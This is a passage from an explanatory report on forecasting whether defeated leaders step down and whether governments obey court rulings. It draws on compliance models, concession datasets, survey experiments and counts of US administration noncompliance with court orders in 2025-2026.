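The model's estimates differ most from older measures in countries where one party won for decades. Przeworski and his co-authors classed India as a democracy from independence and Japan as one from the post-war settlement, because their ruling parties eventually lost and left office. Bas and Stone object that a party willing to leave in 1993 may not have been willing in 1960. They estimate that Japan's Liberal Democrats, who governed from 1955 to 1993, did not become more than 90% likely to accept defeat until the 1980s.

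The estimate for India's ruling Congress Party is around 50% for most of the country's first three decades. Bas and Stone conclude that fear of a refusal helped Congress win in 1951, 1962 and 1971, for which they estimate s at 46.5%, 49.9% and 61.1%. On their account, voters would have preferred another government if Congress had agreed to leave office, but they preferred Congress to a disputed election. Bas and Stone infer this from the fitted equations, so it depends on the assumptions that separate v from s.

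India also shows that a leader's response to losing in court may not predict her response to losing an election. In 1975 a court ruled that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had won her seat in parliament illegally, by using government resources in her campaign. She refused to resign, obtained emergency powers, imprisoned opposition leaders and censored the press. Two years later she called an election that she expected to win, lost it and stepped down.

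### How the model fares outside its own period

Bas and Stone checked their estimates by repeatedly leaving out a random fifth of the elections, fitting the model to the rest and predicting the missing ones. In 95% of the runs, these predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with those of the full model. The results therefore don't depend on a handful of elections, but the check can't show that they are accurate because it compares predictions with each other, not with what leaders did.

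A harder check is to fit the model only to elections before 1990 and predict the later ones. The model's democracy score is 1 where power has just changed hands, 0 where there are no competitive elections, and otherwise the estimated s. The average score after 1990 is 0.72 with only the older data, against 0.62 with the full data. The largest overestimates are in sub-Saharan Africa and Russia. Russia's score for 2000 to 2004 is 0.70 to 0.76 with the older data and 0.36 to 0.44 with the full data. An analyst using the best evidence available in 2000 would therefore have concluded that Putin would probably accept a defeat.

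After the Cold War, a military background became a stronger indicator of non-compliance, while urbanisation and a previous handover became weaker indicators of compliance. The change in the previous handover matters most because it is the strongest indicator in the full sample. The data end in 2008, so a forecaster who applies the coefficients to an election in 2026 has to assume that the indicators have not changed in strength again since then.

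The gap between 0.72 and 0.62 is also a difference between two estimates, since nobody knows which re-elected leaders would have left. A forecaster could score s against real behaviour only for leaders known to have lost. In this data set, those are the leaders who stepped down, all of whom complied by definition, and the few known to have stolen an election. Adding more known thefts would lower the observed compliance rate without any change in how leaders behave.

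### Who concedes

Concessions are easier to observe than stolen elections. Andrew Little, a co-author of the protest model described earlier, and Anne Meng have catalogued concessions in presidential elections worldwide from 1980 to 2024 (*Presidential Election Concessions*). An earlier version, which Meng presented in October 2024, covered 638 elections in 107 countries up to 2020. It sorted losers into those who explicitly admitted defeat, those who made a vague statement, and those who refused or said nothing (Stanford CDDRL). The data also record how many days the main loser took to concede (Stanford FSI's *Throwin’ in the Towel* (2024)).

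According to Brown and Treadwell, losers explicitly conceded after more than 60% of elections from 2020 to 2024, a higher share than in earlier periods. That figure is a poor base rate for whether incumbents will leave office, because most of the losers in such data are challengers. In a post summarising the paper, Little (2025) wrote that concessions are rising mainly in unfair elections, where a loser who concedes may be endorsing a fraud.

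Little considers it "probably causal" that losing incumbents concede more often than other losers. One plausible reason is that an incumbent whose own government ran the election can't easily call it rigged. But selection alone could produce a large gap. Suppose that voters reject 100 incumbents and 100 challengers, and that 60 in each group are willing to concede:

- Of the 40 unwilling incumbents, 30 falsify the count and are never recorded as losers. The official record then shows 70 defeated incumbents, 60 of whom conceded, a rate of 86%.
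- The 30 challengers who beat them go down as losers instead, and none concedes. The record shows 130 defeated challengers, 60 of whom conceded, a rate of 46%.

Incumbents also have advantages that make an official defeat rarer. In *The Global Incumbency Advantage*, Descamps, Marx and colleagues (2026) examined presidential and parliamentary elections since 1945 and found that winning national office raises the chance of keeping it on average, though the effect is short-lived and varies widely between countries. An incumbent who still loses is probably in a country where the count is honest, or has lost too heavily to hide the defeat.

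Theories conflict on how the margin of victory is related to concessions. According to Stanford CDDRL's account of Meng's talk, losers are most likely to concede when the margin is between 5% and 10%. Doubt about the count may explain the lower rate after narrower results. Very wide margins are common where the government has rigged the vote, which gives the loser a good reason not to concede.

### Does one concession lead to another?

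Przeworski has described changing governments through elections as a habit that countries acquire through practice. Bas and Stone's largest effect fits that idea, and they explain it as he would, by arguing that a leader accepts defeat more readily if she has reason to believe that her successor will also accept defeat.

The accounts of the concession data have become more cautious about precedent. The 2024 abstract, as Stanford FSI published it, states that "precedence matters" and that a loser is more likely to concede if the previous loser did. The report of the talk on the same day notes that past concessions don't guarantee future ones, which is compatible with the abstract. The later abstract, for the data up to 2024, makes no claim about precedent, and Little's summary mentions only "weak evidence" that conceding is a norm.

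Concessions could come in runs for two reasons. Each concession might encourage the next, as the idea of a habit implies, or some countries might have trusted counts and weak armies, so that nearly all their losers concede whatever their predecessors did. The same doubt applies to the 23.5 points in Bas and Stone's model, which controls for income and polarisation but can't control for everything that makes a country law-abiding. A forecaster can use a previous handover as an indicator in either case, but persuading one leader to concede would help create a norm only if concessions encourage later ones.

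The model also uses only the most recent election result. As soon as an incumbent wins again, the model treats the country as having no recent handover, even if it has changed governments peacefully many times. India's estimate fell for this reason after the elections of 1984 and 1999, sometimes sharply, although Indian leaders had already accepted defeat more than once. For a real forecast, a longer history is probably a better guide than the last result alone.

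### When a challenge is a bargaining tactic

Disputes over results are fairly common even in democracies. *Post-Election Disputes in Democracies* (Hernandez-Huerta, 2015) examined how the runner-up behaved in 180 democratic presidential elections between 1974 and 2012 and found that 21% of them, or about 38, ended in a dispute. The later journal article on the subject covered 164 elections in 31 democracies, according to the Kellogg Institute.

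He argues that many losers dispute the result to extract concessions from the winner, not mainly to expose fraud. Parties with a weak negotiating position in the legislature were more likely to challenge a presidential result, even after he controlled for the quality of the election and the margin of victory. A party that lacks the seats to block the president's laws has to find leverage outside the legislature. He also compared 74 elections for governor in Mexico and interviewed 21 of the runners-up about their motives.

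If he is right, a challenge is much weaker evidence of lasting refusal than it appears, because a party that disputes a result to win cabinet posts will stop once it has them. The party's position in the legislature is also known on election night, so a forecaster can use it to help predict a dispute before the loser has said anything.

More recent figures come from the *Disputed Elections data set* (2024) by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that studies democracy. It covers almost all national elections between May 2020 and April 2024. A losing candidate or party publicly rejected the outcome in one election in five, somebody went to court in one in five, and opposition parties boycotted one in ten (*Executive Summary*). A refusal by any loser counts, however minor the party (*6. Disputed Elections Methodology*), so the data set would count a rejection by a party with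 1% of the vote the same as one by a president who controls the army.

These figures look alike but answer different questions:

| Whose behaviour | What counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders whom voters reject | Steps down | 1945–2008 | 69% in an average case (estimated) |
| Main losers of presidential elections | Explicitly admits defeat | 2020–2024 | More than 60% |
| Runners-up in democratic presidential elections | Disputes the result | 1974–2012 | 21% |
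| Any losing candidate or party in a national election | Publicly rejects the result | 2020–2024 | About 20% |

Only the top row gives a conditional probability of compliance for people who hold power, and that estimate depends on the model. The 21% figure leaves out autocracies, includes many challengers, and counts lawful petitions that ended in acceptance, so it does not mean that 79% of defeated presidents leave.

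### Recent elections

Elections held after the model's data end give a rough idea of whether its indicators still work. In Botswana in October 2024, President Masisi's party fell to four of the 65 parliamentary seats that Brown and Treadwell count. He conceded early and handed over power within days. In Mauritius the following month, the governing coalition won none of the 62 directly elected seats. Prime Minister Pravind Jugnauth conceded the day after the vote and resigned once the results were official. The governing parties' presidential candidates in Ghana and Senegal also conceded that year before the official results.

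The ruling party had won the previous election in all four countries, so the strongest indicator wrongly suggested that the losing side would not step down. With torture-convention ratification at its 2016 level, the formula gives an otherwise average leader without a recent handover only a 42% chance of stepping down. Four such leaders picked at random would all comply about 3% of the time, but Brown and Treadwell chose these four as examples of gracious losers. In Ghana and Senegal, the defeated candidate also wasn't the sitting president, so he had no presidency to give up.

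Looking further back in history improves the indicator for Ghana, where John Mahama conceded as a sitting president in 2016, and for Senegal, where Abdou Diouf had done so in 2000. It doesn't help for Botswana, or for Nigeria in 2015, when Goodluck Jonathan became the country's first sitting president to accept defeat. A country's first handover has no precedent, so an indicator based on precedent will miss it.

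Brown and Treadwell name the United States in 2020 and Brazil in 2022 as prominent democracies that failed to produce a gracious concession, even though the previous election in both countries had removed the party in power and income in the United States is among the highest in the world. Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro did leave office when their terms ended, so the model would code both as stepping down, although supporters of each man stormed the national legislature. For Bolsonaro, a former army captain, the table gives an 81% chance of stepping down, based on a previous handover and a military background. Whether that forecast was right depends on whether leaving office is enough to count as honouring the result.

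The model omits public pledges made before the vote. Liberia's main parties signed a declaration in 2023 committing them to accept the results and take disputes to court, and President George Weah conceded when he lost later that year. Brown and Treadwell recommend such pledges, and parties in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Zambia have signed similar pacts against violence. Leaders who already intend to comply may be the most willing to sign, so a pledge could be useful for forecasting even if it changes nobody's mind. To test this, researchers would have to compare how often signatories and non-signatories complied after losing.

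Nicolás Maduro's refusal to accept defeat in Venezuela in July 2024 is the clearest of these cases. His opponent, Edmundo González, was in exile in Spain by September, and the United States, the European Union and several Latin American countries did not recognise the result, as Khaleej Times reports. Most of the indicators pointed towards refusal, since no incumbent had stepped down after the previous election, politics was deeply polarised and the torture convention was in force across most of the world.

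In the model, however, leaders who are politically distant from the United States are more likely to step down, and Maduro's government was among Washington's most determined opponents. The model has no variable for other protectors a leader may have. The size of the defeat did not make Maduro leave either, though it may have helped persuade Masisi and Jugnauth to go.

Concession data coded from the official result would omit Maduro's refusal and instead record González as a challenger who refused to accept defeat.

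## Experiments on whether the public punishes defiance

In many theories of compliance, the loser gives way because voters or protesters would punish refusal. Political scientists have tested this by describing an act of defiance to some survey respondents but not to others, and comparing the answers. Most of these experiments show some penalty, usually a modest one. The results differ on whether people punish politicians from their own party.

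### Voters choosing between candidates

*Democracy in America?* (Graham and Svolik, 2020) reports a 2018 experiment in which 1,691 Americans each made 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature. The experiment randomly varied the candidates' age, race, profession, party and policies, among other things. In some pairs it also randomly gave one candidate an undemocratic position, such as that the governor should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges whom the other party had appointed. The other candidate's record instead included something harmless, such as serving on a committee that sets the legislature's schedule.

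Taking an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's support by 11.7 percentage points, from 50% to 38.3%. Endorsing defiance of the courts reduced support by 14.1 points, more than any other undemocratic position except prosecuting journalists. Respondents punished candidates even more severely for extramarital affairs and underpaying taxes.

These averages include many pairs of candidates that voters would rarely see, such as a Democrat with conservative policies facing a liberal Republican. When Graham and Svolik kept only the combinations of party and policy typical of real elections, the penalty shrank to 3.5 points. That would be enough to defeat a candidate on course for 52% of a two-party vote, but not one on course for 55%.

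Most respondents also chose their own party's candidate even when that candidate had an undemocratic position. The share who did so fell from 63.1% when neither candidate had such a position to 54.8% when their own candidate had one, so only about 13% of these supporters defected. An undemocratic candidate from the other party lost 34% of the respondents who would otherwise have crossed over.

Graham and Svolik explain the small penalty with a model in which voters care about both policy and democracy. With one policy issue, a voter's payoff from candidate j is

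u = −a(x − xⱼ)² − d·Mⱼ

Here x is the policy the voter wants, xⱼ is the candidate's policy, and a is how much the issue matters to the voter. M is 1 for an undemocratic candidate and 0 otherwise, and d is how much the voter cares about democracy. Some voters will choose the more democratic candidate whichever of the two that is. They lie in a band around the midpoint between the two platforms, and the width of the band is

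d / (a·|x₁ − x₂|)

If the candidates move twice as far apart, the band of voters who would desert an undemocratic candidate becomes half as wide, even if voters care about democracy as much as before. The experiment's results are consistent with this. When the two platforms matched or their differences cancelled out, 15.9% of respondents deserted the undemocratic candidate, and the share was substantially lower when the platforms were as far apart as possible. The distance between the parties can therefore give a forecaster information that is missing from a survey of democratic values.

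A real election gave a similar result. On the eve of Montana's May 2017 special election for the US House of Representatives, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Absentee voters had already cast their ballots, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with people who voted after hearing the news. Only politically moderate precincts punished Gianforte by voting across party lines, and he won 50.2% to 44.1%. However, assaulting a journalist is a different offence from disobeying a court.

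Svolik and others later ran a related test in seven European countries. According to the summary in *Winners' Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?* (Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues, 2026), supporters of populist, radical and nationalist right parties were the least likely to punish their preferred party for undermining democracy, both where such parties had governed and where they had not. A national average can therefore hide the responses of the group that matters most, the supporters of the politician who might refuse to honour a loss.

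### When an executive ignores a court

Graham and Svolik's candidates only recommended defiance, whereas *The Efficacy of Judicial Review* (Driscoll, Krehbiel and Nelson, 2025) studies executives who go ahead with a policy after a court has ruled against it. Its survey experiments took place in the United States, Germany, Hungary and Poland during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments were imposing similar restrictions and courts were reviewing them. In one experiment, all respondents read about an executive going ahead with a lockdown, but some were told that the constitutional court had approved it and others that the court had struck it down. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of the ruling from people's opinions of lockdowns.

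The three researchers described their results on a podcast from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank (Grossmann 2025, *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?*). In the United States and Germany, a court ruling against a policy made people less willing to accept it. In Hungary and Poland, where governments had brought the courts under political influence, it did not. Even where the court was independent, the penalty came from citizens who valued the rule of law, and Nelson said its size "isn't enormous".

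Driscoll and colleagues also varied the party of the executive and, in a separate experiment, the party of whoever brought the case. Neither change removed the effect of the ruling. Graham and Svolik found that voters are lenient towards their own side, but they measured vote choice rather than disapproval. A respondent can disapprove of an unlawful lockdown without giving anything up, whereas voting against an undemocratic candidate may mean accepting a party and policies she dislikes. Many people could therefore disapprove of defiance by their own side and still vote for their party's candidate.

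In early 2025 the researchers ran a new survey about Donald Trump. They found that ignoring a court did not reduce his support among Democrats, who already opposed what he was doing. If only 5% of a group approve of a president, defiance can't lower his approval there by more than 5 points. Any loss of support had to come from Republicans, and Nelson added that few of them were upset by such acts.

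*Executives Strike Back* (Montgomery, Rogol and Fleming, 2024) found that defiance can even win votes. Some American respondents read that recent court decisions against one political party violated rights or came from a politicised court, and that the party's current or former president and some of its governors planned to ignore them. A control group read nothing relevant. Reading about the decisions made members of that party more supportive of ignoring the Supreme Court and more willing to vote for an executive from their party who did so.

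The experiment can't separate the effect of the politicians' endorsement from that of the arguments that came with it, and respondents heard no reply from the other side. But real partisans often hear the news in much the same way. The two sets of experiments suggest that a ruling by a trusted court reduces support for an executive when people hear mainly about the ruling, and that this loss can disappear or become a gain when party leaders explain why the court deserves to be ignored. A politician who attacks a court for months before it rules may therefore be preparing supporters to accept defiance, as well as showing hostility to the judges.

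### When people learn how often officials disobey

These experiments describe one act of defiance at a time, but courts issue thousands of orders and officials ignore some of them. Publicising officials' overall record of compliance could put public pressure on them, but it could also persuade people that disobedience is normal and that going to court is pointless.

*Public Reactions to Noncompliance with Judicial Orders* (2021) tested this with a real rate of noncompliance. The researchers tracked compliance with judges' orders in the Colombian tutela, a procedure that lets people ask a judge to order a state body to stop violating their rights. They then presented the rate of noncompliance in three online survey experiments with national quota samples. Respondents found the rate highly unacceptable, whatever mitigating circumstances the researchers described. Their reactions also depended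 on how much compliance they had expected.

The most likely explanation is that people judge a rate of defiance partly by whether it surprises them. If officials ignored 25% of orders, that is bad news to someone who expected 5%, but may relieve someone who expected 40%.

If people punish defiance because it surprises them, they would gradually punish routine defiance less. Suppose the public expects officials to ignore 5% of orders, officials ignore 25% every year, and each year people move their expectation halfway towards what they have just seen. The surprise is 20 percentage points in the first year, 10 in the second and 5 in the third. A reaction proportional to surprise would fall by three-quarters in two years, although officials had not changed their behaviour. An actor who got through the strong reaction to the first few acts of defiance would therefore face less resistance later.

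Evidence from real elections is consistent with this. According to Montgomery and colleagues, Krehbiel's 2021 study of more than 70 countries found that voters were more likely to punish governments for disobeying courts where respect for the judiciary was already the norm. But those countries may differ in other ways, such as having freer elections, which make punishment easier.

American polls suggest that people's principles, at least, change slowly. In February 2025, in the first weeks of Trump's second term, the advocacy group States United and YouGov surveyed 1,019 adults for *Americans Agree*, which included questions about obedience to court rulings. In States United's later poll, *Americans Continue to Agree*, a substantial majority still thought the president should respect court rulings, with strong agreement among Republicans. By May 2026, judges had found that his administration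 had violated court orders in at least 31 lawsuits, according to the Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP report on Trump administration's defiance of lower court orders* (2026).

Even if disapproval of defiance holds steady, the public may be getting used to it. People can still think that a president should obey the courts but stop expecting him to, and the experiments suggest that this expectation affects how strongly they react. A forecaster needs survey data on both what people think a president should do and what they expect him to do.

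### Winning, losing and disliking the other side

A defeated party's supporters also matter because a leader who wants to reject the result needs their help. Political scientists use the term losers' consent for these supporters' willingness to accept the result, recognise the winner's right to govern and obey its laws. Many studies have inferred this consent from how satisfied people are with democracy, and by that measure it looks increasingly fragile. *The development of the winner-loser gap* (Dawson, 2026) combines 1.2 million survey responses from 92 democracies between 1995 and 2024. Over that period, the gap in satisfaction between winners and losers almost doubled, mainly because losers became less satisfied. The analysis links this growth more to weakening democratic institutions than to polarisation.

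Dissatisfied losers may still accept the rules, however, so Tomic and colleagues examine dissatisfaction and acceptance of the rules separately. They used surveys taken after 35 elections in 30 countries between 2016 and 2021. Respondents said how satisfied they were with democracy and whether they agreed with two statements: that the will of the majority should prevail even over minority rights, and that a strong leader is good even if he bends the rules to get things done.

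On five-point scales, winners were 0.19 points more satisfied than losers after the researchers allowed for the size of the party each person had voted for. The gap was 0.06 points on each of the other two questions. Among people who most disliked rival parties, the gap in satisfaction grew to about half a point, but the other two gaps did not.

Winners and losers may have differed before the vote, so Tomic and colleagues also looked for elections in which people unexpectedly became winners or losers while a survey was under way. After New Zealand's 2017 election, the National Party expected to lead the next government until a smaller party chose Labour as its partner. Researchers interviewed 1,019 people before the announcement and 789 after it. Labour voters became fonder of rule-bending leaders, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. National voters did not, although their satisfaction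 fell by 0.30 points.

Chile's presidential runoff in December 2021 also took place during a survey, of 1,084 people. After Gabriel Boric won, his voters' trust in the government rose by 0.63 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Neither his voters nor those of his opponent, José Antonio Kast, significantly changed their views on majority rule, minority rights or a strong leader who would abolish the legislature. Dislike of rival parties, measured before the election, made no difference to this result.

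These findings are reassuring about how defeat affects ordinary voters. They fit Kuipers's study of Indonesian candidates, in which losers trusted elections slightly less but still backed democracy. But the surveys didn't ask whether a defeated leader should leave office, which is closer to what a forecaster wants to know. Support for democratic rules can also be weak even if defeat doesn't change it. The average answer on the rule-bending leader was 2.82 out of 5, not far below the midpoint, so a leader who wants to defy a result may already have plenty of sympathisers.

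### How much weight to give public opinion

Public opinion affects compliance only if the actor expects it to have consequences. In 1978 Jimmy Carter received a memo about an injunction that barred him from receiving documents from his own appointees. Montgomery and colleagues quote his note to his counsel: "I prefer to ignore him. Consequences?" The experiments help predict the consequences for an elected politician who disobeys a court and must seek re-election. They are much less useful for a president who has lost an election and refuses to leave, because she may never hold another fair one. Only protesters, officials or soldiers can stop her, and disapproving of her in a survey carries none of the risks of protesting.

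Protest also depends on what people expect others to do, which a survey of private opinions does not measure. It would help to ask respondents how many of their neighbours they think would protest, and whether they would join if that many did.

The experiments also make defiance unusually easy to see. Graham and Svolik included small steps of doubtful legality and described them neutrally, but respondents still read about them just before choosing. Real voters may never hear that an agency obeyed an order three months late or carried out half of it. Driscoll and colleagues likewise assume that somebody has sued and won in time, while Nelson points out that a court can't retroactively give people the medication they missed while a case was pending. Voters therefore probably punish slow or partial compliance less than respondents punished defiance in the experiments.

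A national poll showing that most people want rulings obeyed should hardly change a forecast, because large majorities endorse obedience even while a government is disobeying. It would be more useful to know whether the actor's own supporters consider this court independent, whether they expect its rulings to be obeyed, and whether they would give up a policy they want in order to punish defiance. Even then, a penalty of 3.5 points matters mainly to a politician who faces a close and fair election soon.

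A company faces no such election. Public anger can harm it through customers, employees, investors or legislators, but these experiments tested none of those effects, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how much defiance would harm a company.

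## Records of governments that lose in their own courts

Court records show what governments did after they lost, whereas surveys measure how people might react to defiance. Some researchers code how agencies responded to a long series of rulings, and others compare a few disputes closely. Since 2025 journalists and lawyers have also counted the cases in which American judges found that the government had disobeyed them. Each method misses something. A count of judges' findings leaves out every violation that nobody took back to court, and a close comparison of two disputes can't supply a base rate. In *Compliance*, Kapiszewski and Taylor recommend combining several methods and propose one framework for measuring compliance and another for explaining it.

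### Agencies, presidents and governors before 2025

*Explaining federal bureaucratic compliance with supreme court opinions* (Spriggs, 1997) used the same family of equations as Bas and Stone to model how US federal agencies carried out Supreme Court opinions from the 1953 to 1990 terms. Agencies generally complied, though they sometimes responded in self-interested ways. The content of the opinion, the characteristics of the agency and support from groups in society helped explain whether an agency complied.

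Spriggs thinks open defiance was absent probably because agencies and the Court depend on each other. An agency that loses one case will soon be back in court defending another decision. His evidence may overstate how readily agencies obey trial judges, because it comes from the highest court, whose rulings agencies cannot appeal.

Staton supported his explanation of why President Zedillo obeyed at once and Governor Cervera delayed by arguing that other likely causes were about equal in the two disputes. Both men cared about the policy at stake, both disputes were in the news and easy to understand, and the Supreme Court had similar support. In Yucatán, 52% of people polled thought the Court had behaved well in the dispute, and 50% of Mexicans approved of it in general.

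Zedillo's party had already lost the presidency, so voters could no longer punish him, but he wanted to be remembered as a democratic reformer. Cervera had no such reputation to lose, and 74% of likely voters who supported his party rated his conduct as good or very good, although the poll was taken a week after he had finally released the money. A forecaster would have learned more from each man's ambitions and supporters than from the court's general popularity.

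Cervera's earlier conduct in the same dispute was also a warning. In August 2000 his party's legislators extended the terms of a friendly electoral council without the required four-fifths majority. A federal tribunal annulled the extension and ordered a new vote on the candidates. The legislators then tightened the qualifications, which cut the list from 59 nominees to 14, exactly the number they needed. The party or its affiliated organisations had proposed all 14.

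The tribunal struck that down too, and eventually chose a council itself. Cervera's government withheld that council's funding, and for nearly two months Yucatán had two rival councils. When the Supreme Court ruled the following spring, this history was good reason to expect a delay.

### Contempt findings without penalties

American judges can hold a disobedient agency or official in contempt of court, but they have rarely succeeded in punishing one. Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, searched thousands of cases and found just over 80 opinions with a contempt finding against a federal agency or its officials, according to The Regulatory Review's *Achieving Agency Compliance*. Judges tried to fine an agency in only 12 cases, and appeals courts consistently blocked the fines. In nine cases a judge initially fined an individual official. In four, a judge ordered an official to jail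 or credibly threatened to, and higher courts intervened in those cases too.

Even a fine that survived an appeal might cost the agency and its officials little. The money would typically come from a government-wide fund instead of the agency's own budget, and agencies would very probably reimburse officials who were fined personally. F is therefore close to zero in the earlier formula for companies, so the gain from disobeying should nearly always exceed the expected penalty.

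Parrillo argues that contempt findings still work because officials "live in a community with a strong norm of compliance with court orders". A finding shames them in front of colleagues whose respect they want. He suggests that appeals judges protect this effect when they block a fine on narrow grounds without announcing that such fines are illegal, because they want disobedience to keep looking rare and deviant.

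If that community changes, the same finding has much less effect. An official whose superiors admire defiance may gain from being in contempt, and findings also cause less shame if they become routine. Parrillo gives a mild example of divided loyalty, in which an official may accept the shame of contempt to keep his credibility among scientists. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2026), a legal website's catalogue of judges' criticisms, includes a more recent example of a government attorney whose employer placed him on leave for being candid with a court.

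Decades of agencies obeying judges are weak evidence of whether a government will obey them after it has replaced or intimidated its lawyers. Such changes are often visible before a ruling, so a forecaster can look for dismissals and resignations among the people who would normally tell a minister that an order is binding.

### Counts of disobedience since January 2025

The count of at least 31 lawsuits mentioned earlier comes from an Associated Press review of court records from the first 15 months of Donald Trump's second term. The lawsuits covered issues including mass layoffs, deportations and spending cuts. They made up about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked the administration's actions (Thanawala, 2026, *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*), which implies a total of roughly 250.

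In four more lawsuits, judges criticised the response to their orders without clearly finding a violation. Judges had also recently identified more than 250 instances of noncompliance in individual immigration petitions, such as holding people past their court-ordered release dates.

Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 lawsuits. In 15 of the 31, an appeals court or the Supreme Court allowed the underlying policy, limited the district judge's efforts to correct or punish the violation, or both.

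The White House spokeswoman, Abigail Jackson, replied that higher courts had overturned "unlawful district court rulings" and that the administration would "continue to comply with lawful court rulings". Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, said that officials were "generally complying, appealing and winning". The figures partly support him, since judges found no violation in about seven out of eight lawsuits and higher courts often ruled for the administration. But an official who ignores an order and later wins the appeal has still disobeyed it in the meantime. Jackson's promise covers only lawful rulings, whereas an order normally binds the government until a court lifts it, even if the government considers it unlawful.

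Democratic presidents had appointed 22 of the judges who confirmed violations, and Republican presidents had appointed seven. This difference depends on how many of these cases each group heard, so it doesn't show whether either group was biased.

The one-in-eight figure doesn't mean that officials complied 88% of the time. A judge finds a violation only if the plaintiffs notice it and go back to court. In some of the other lawsuits, a higher court may have suspended the order before officials had much time to violate it.

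Other counts use different definitions. NationofChange's *Trump administration defies one in three court orders, undermining rule of law* (2025) summarises a Washington Post review of 337 lawsuits. *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders* (Pompilio and Wittes, 2026) covers only immigration detainees who filed habeas petitions, which ask a judge to decide whether their detention is lawful.

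| Source | Cases covered | What counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| NationofChange, on the Washington Post | 165 rulings against the administration, to July 2025 | Refusing, misrepresenting facts, withholding documents or using procedural workarounds | 57 (35%) |
| Thanawala | Lawsuits in which courts blocked an action, first 15 months | A judge ruled that the administration was violating an order | 31 (about 12%) |
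| Just Security | Lawsuits other than the recent wave of habeas petitions, to March 2026 | A judge expressed concern about noncompliance | 34 |
| Pompilio and Wittes | Immigration habeas cases, to April 2026 | A judge found a violation, including late paperwork | 300 |
| Just Security | Immigration habeas cases, to June 2026 | Noncompliance that judges documented or the government admitted | At least 740 |

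The first two rows describe the same government in overlapping periods, but one rate is 12% and the other is 35%. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of compliance, so a forecaster who uses either figure as a base rate also adopts its definition.

Forecasters who relied on the records of earlier presidents would have been badly surprised. Legal scholars and former judges told the Associated Press they could recall at most a few violations of court orders in the four-year term of any other recent administration, including Trump's first. Opponents had filed more than 700 lawsuits, which explains part of the increase. A fair comparison would need the share of adverse orders that earlier administrations violated, which is harder to find than such recollections.

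Judges have also become more willing to find violations. Courts traditionally presume that officials have done their duty properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. This is the "presumption of regularity" in the title of Just Security's catalogue, which by March 2026 listed 90 cases in which judges distrusted the government's information or statements. Liam O'Grady, a former federal judge, told the Associated Press that this loss of trust is making judges "more aggressive in accusing the government of bad faith". The same conduct might have passed without comment ten years ago. But a government that loses judges' trust by disobeying them will also find its next case harder to win.

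### Late compliance and final refusal

The habeas cases show how much a forecast can depend on its deadline. Pompilio and Wittes used Anthropic's Claude to write programs that searched court dockets, and human analysts checked each case. The most common violation, in 143 of the 300 cases, was a failure to file a document the judge had ordered, though some of those documents arrived only an hour late. In 110 cases the government failed to release a detainee on time. In eight it deported someone a judge had ordered it not to remove.

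Nearly all these cases ended in compliance. Judges issued further orders, held hearings and threatened contempt or daily fines, but seldom found anyone in contempt. The probability that the government will release a person by Friday could therefore be very different from the probability that it will release them at all. Nobody can calculate either probability from the 300 cases, because the data set leaves out the petitions in which the government obeyed at once.

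Some of the delay came from overload. Two-thirds of the cases were in Minnesota, where a large immigration operation produced more petitions than the local government lawyers could handle. But a lack of staff doesn't easily explain one Minnesota case, in which a judge ordered the government at 10:06 a.m. not to move a detainee out of the state, and the government moved him at 2:10 p.m. A forecaster should ask whether an agency has the staff to obey as well as whether it wants to, since an understaffed agency can miss a deadline without having decided to defy the court.

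The judges were much less successful at punishing anyone. They generally closed a case once the government complied, and usually nobody identified the people responsible. An official who delays may therefore face few personal consequences, which gives him less reason to comply promptly next time.

### How legalistic noncompliance works

Most of the disputes over policy involve a government that insists it is obeying. Deacon and Litman (2026), in *Legalistic Noncompliance*, give that name to the use of legal language as cover for disobedience. Their shorter account, which names its authors in the reverse order as Litman and Deacon, in *How to Hide a Constitutional Crisis*, describes the deportation flights to El Salvador in March 2025. The dispute went through four steps:

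1. **The order.** At a hearing, a federal judge in Washington barred removals under the Alien Enemies Act, a law of 1798. He told the government to bring back anyone on a plane that was in the air or about to take off, even if that meant turning the plane around.
2. **The act.** The government landed at least two planes in El Salvador and transferred the passengers to a large prison.
3. **The argument.** Government lawyers said they had obeyed. To "remove" people, they argued, meant taking them out of United States territory, and the planes had already left it. They also argued that the judge's later written order replaced his spoken one and did not repeat the instruction about the planes.
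4. **The finding.** The judge rejected these arguments. As Just Security records, he found "willful" disobedience and probable cause for criminal contempt.

Litman and Deacon consider the argument baseless. They write that in immigration matters, removal means taking someone to another country that then admits them, and that the written order had incorporated the terms of the hearing. But the argument could be useful without persuading the judge, because the passengers were in a foreign prison before the lawyers began to debate what the order meant.

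Officials can also repeat a forbidden act with a new justification. After a court halted a freeze on foreign aid, the administration cancelled all but 500 of more than 6,000 contracts at the aid agency USAID, saying it had reviewed each one within a few weeks. After a judge stopped mass terminations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, it sent dismissal notices to more than 1,000 employees there and made a similar claim. The Yucatán legislators did much the same when they rewrote the qualifications for the electoral council, so forecasters face this problem with more than one government.

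In a third version, the government keeps the forbidden policy but makes it conditional. Judge William Smith barred the Department of Homeland Security from requiring states to help with immigration enforcement to get disaster relief. The department kept the requirement in some grants but said it would apply only if a higher court overrode the injunction. Smith, a George W. Bush nominee, called this "ham-handed" and concluded that officials were flouting his order.

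Some of these disputes are real disagreements about what an order means. In December 2025 a judge permanently blocked the Education Department from discontinuing grants for school mental-health staff. The department then initially funded schools for only six months. California and 15 other states said this circumvented the injunction, while the department's lawyers said the judge had not forbidden a six-month limit. School districts issued layoff notices before she could rule on the dispute. Deacon and Litman don't offer a standard for when judges should reject such arguments. A forecaster can avoid having to judge them by asking whether a judge will find a violation by a given date, but this misses any evasion that no judge rules on.

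The law professors Deacon and Litman argue that legalistic noncompliance attracts less public attention than open refusal, but that judges and officials can still see it. They warn that it may prepare the way for open refusal, or for "legalized noncompliance", in which courts write rules that let judges declare the government compliant when it has done little or nothing. Some cases already come close to open refusal. In one that Just Security lists, the government missed an injunction's 30-day limit for processing social services and confirmed in court that it did not intend to do anything about it.

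### Three Supreme Court defeats in 2026

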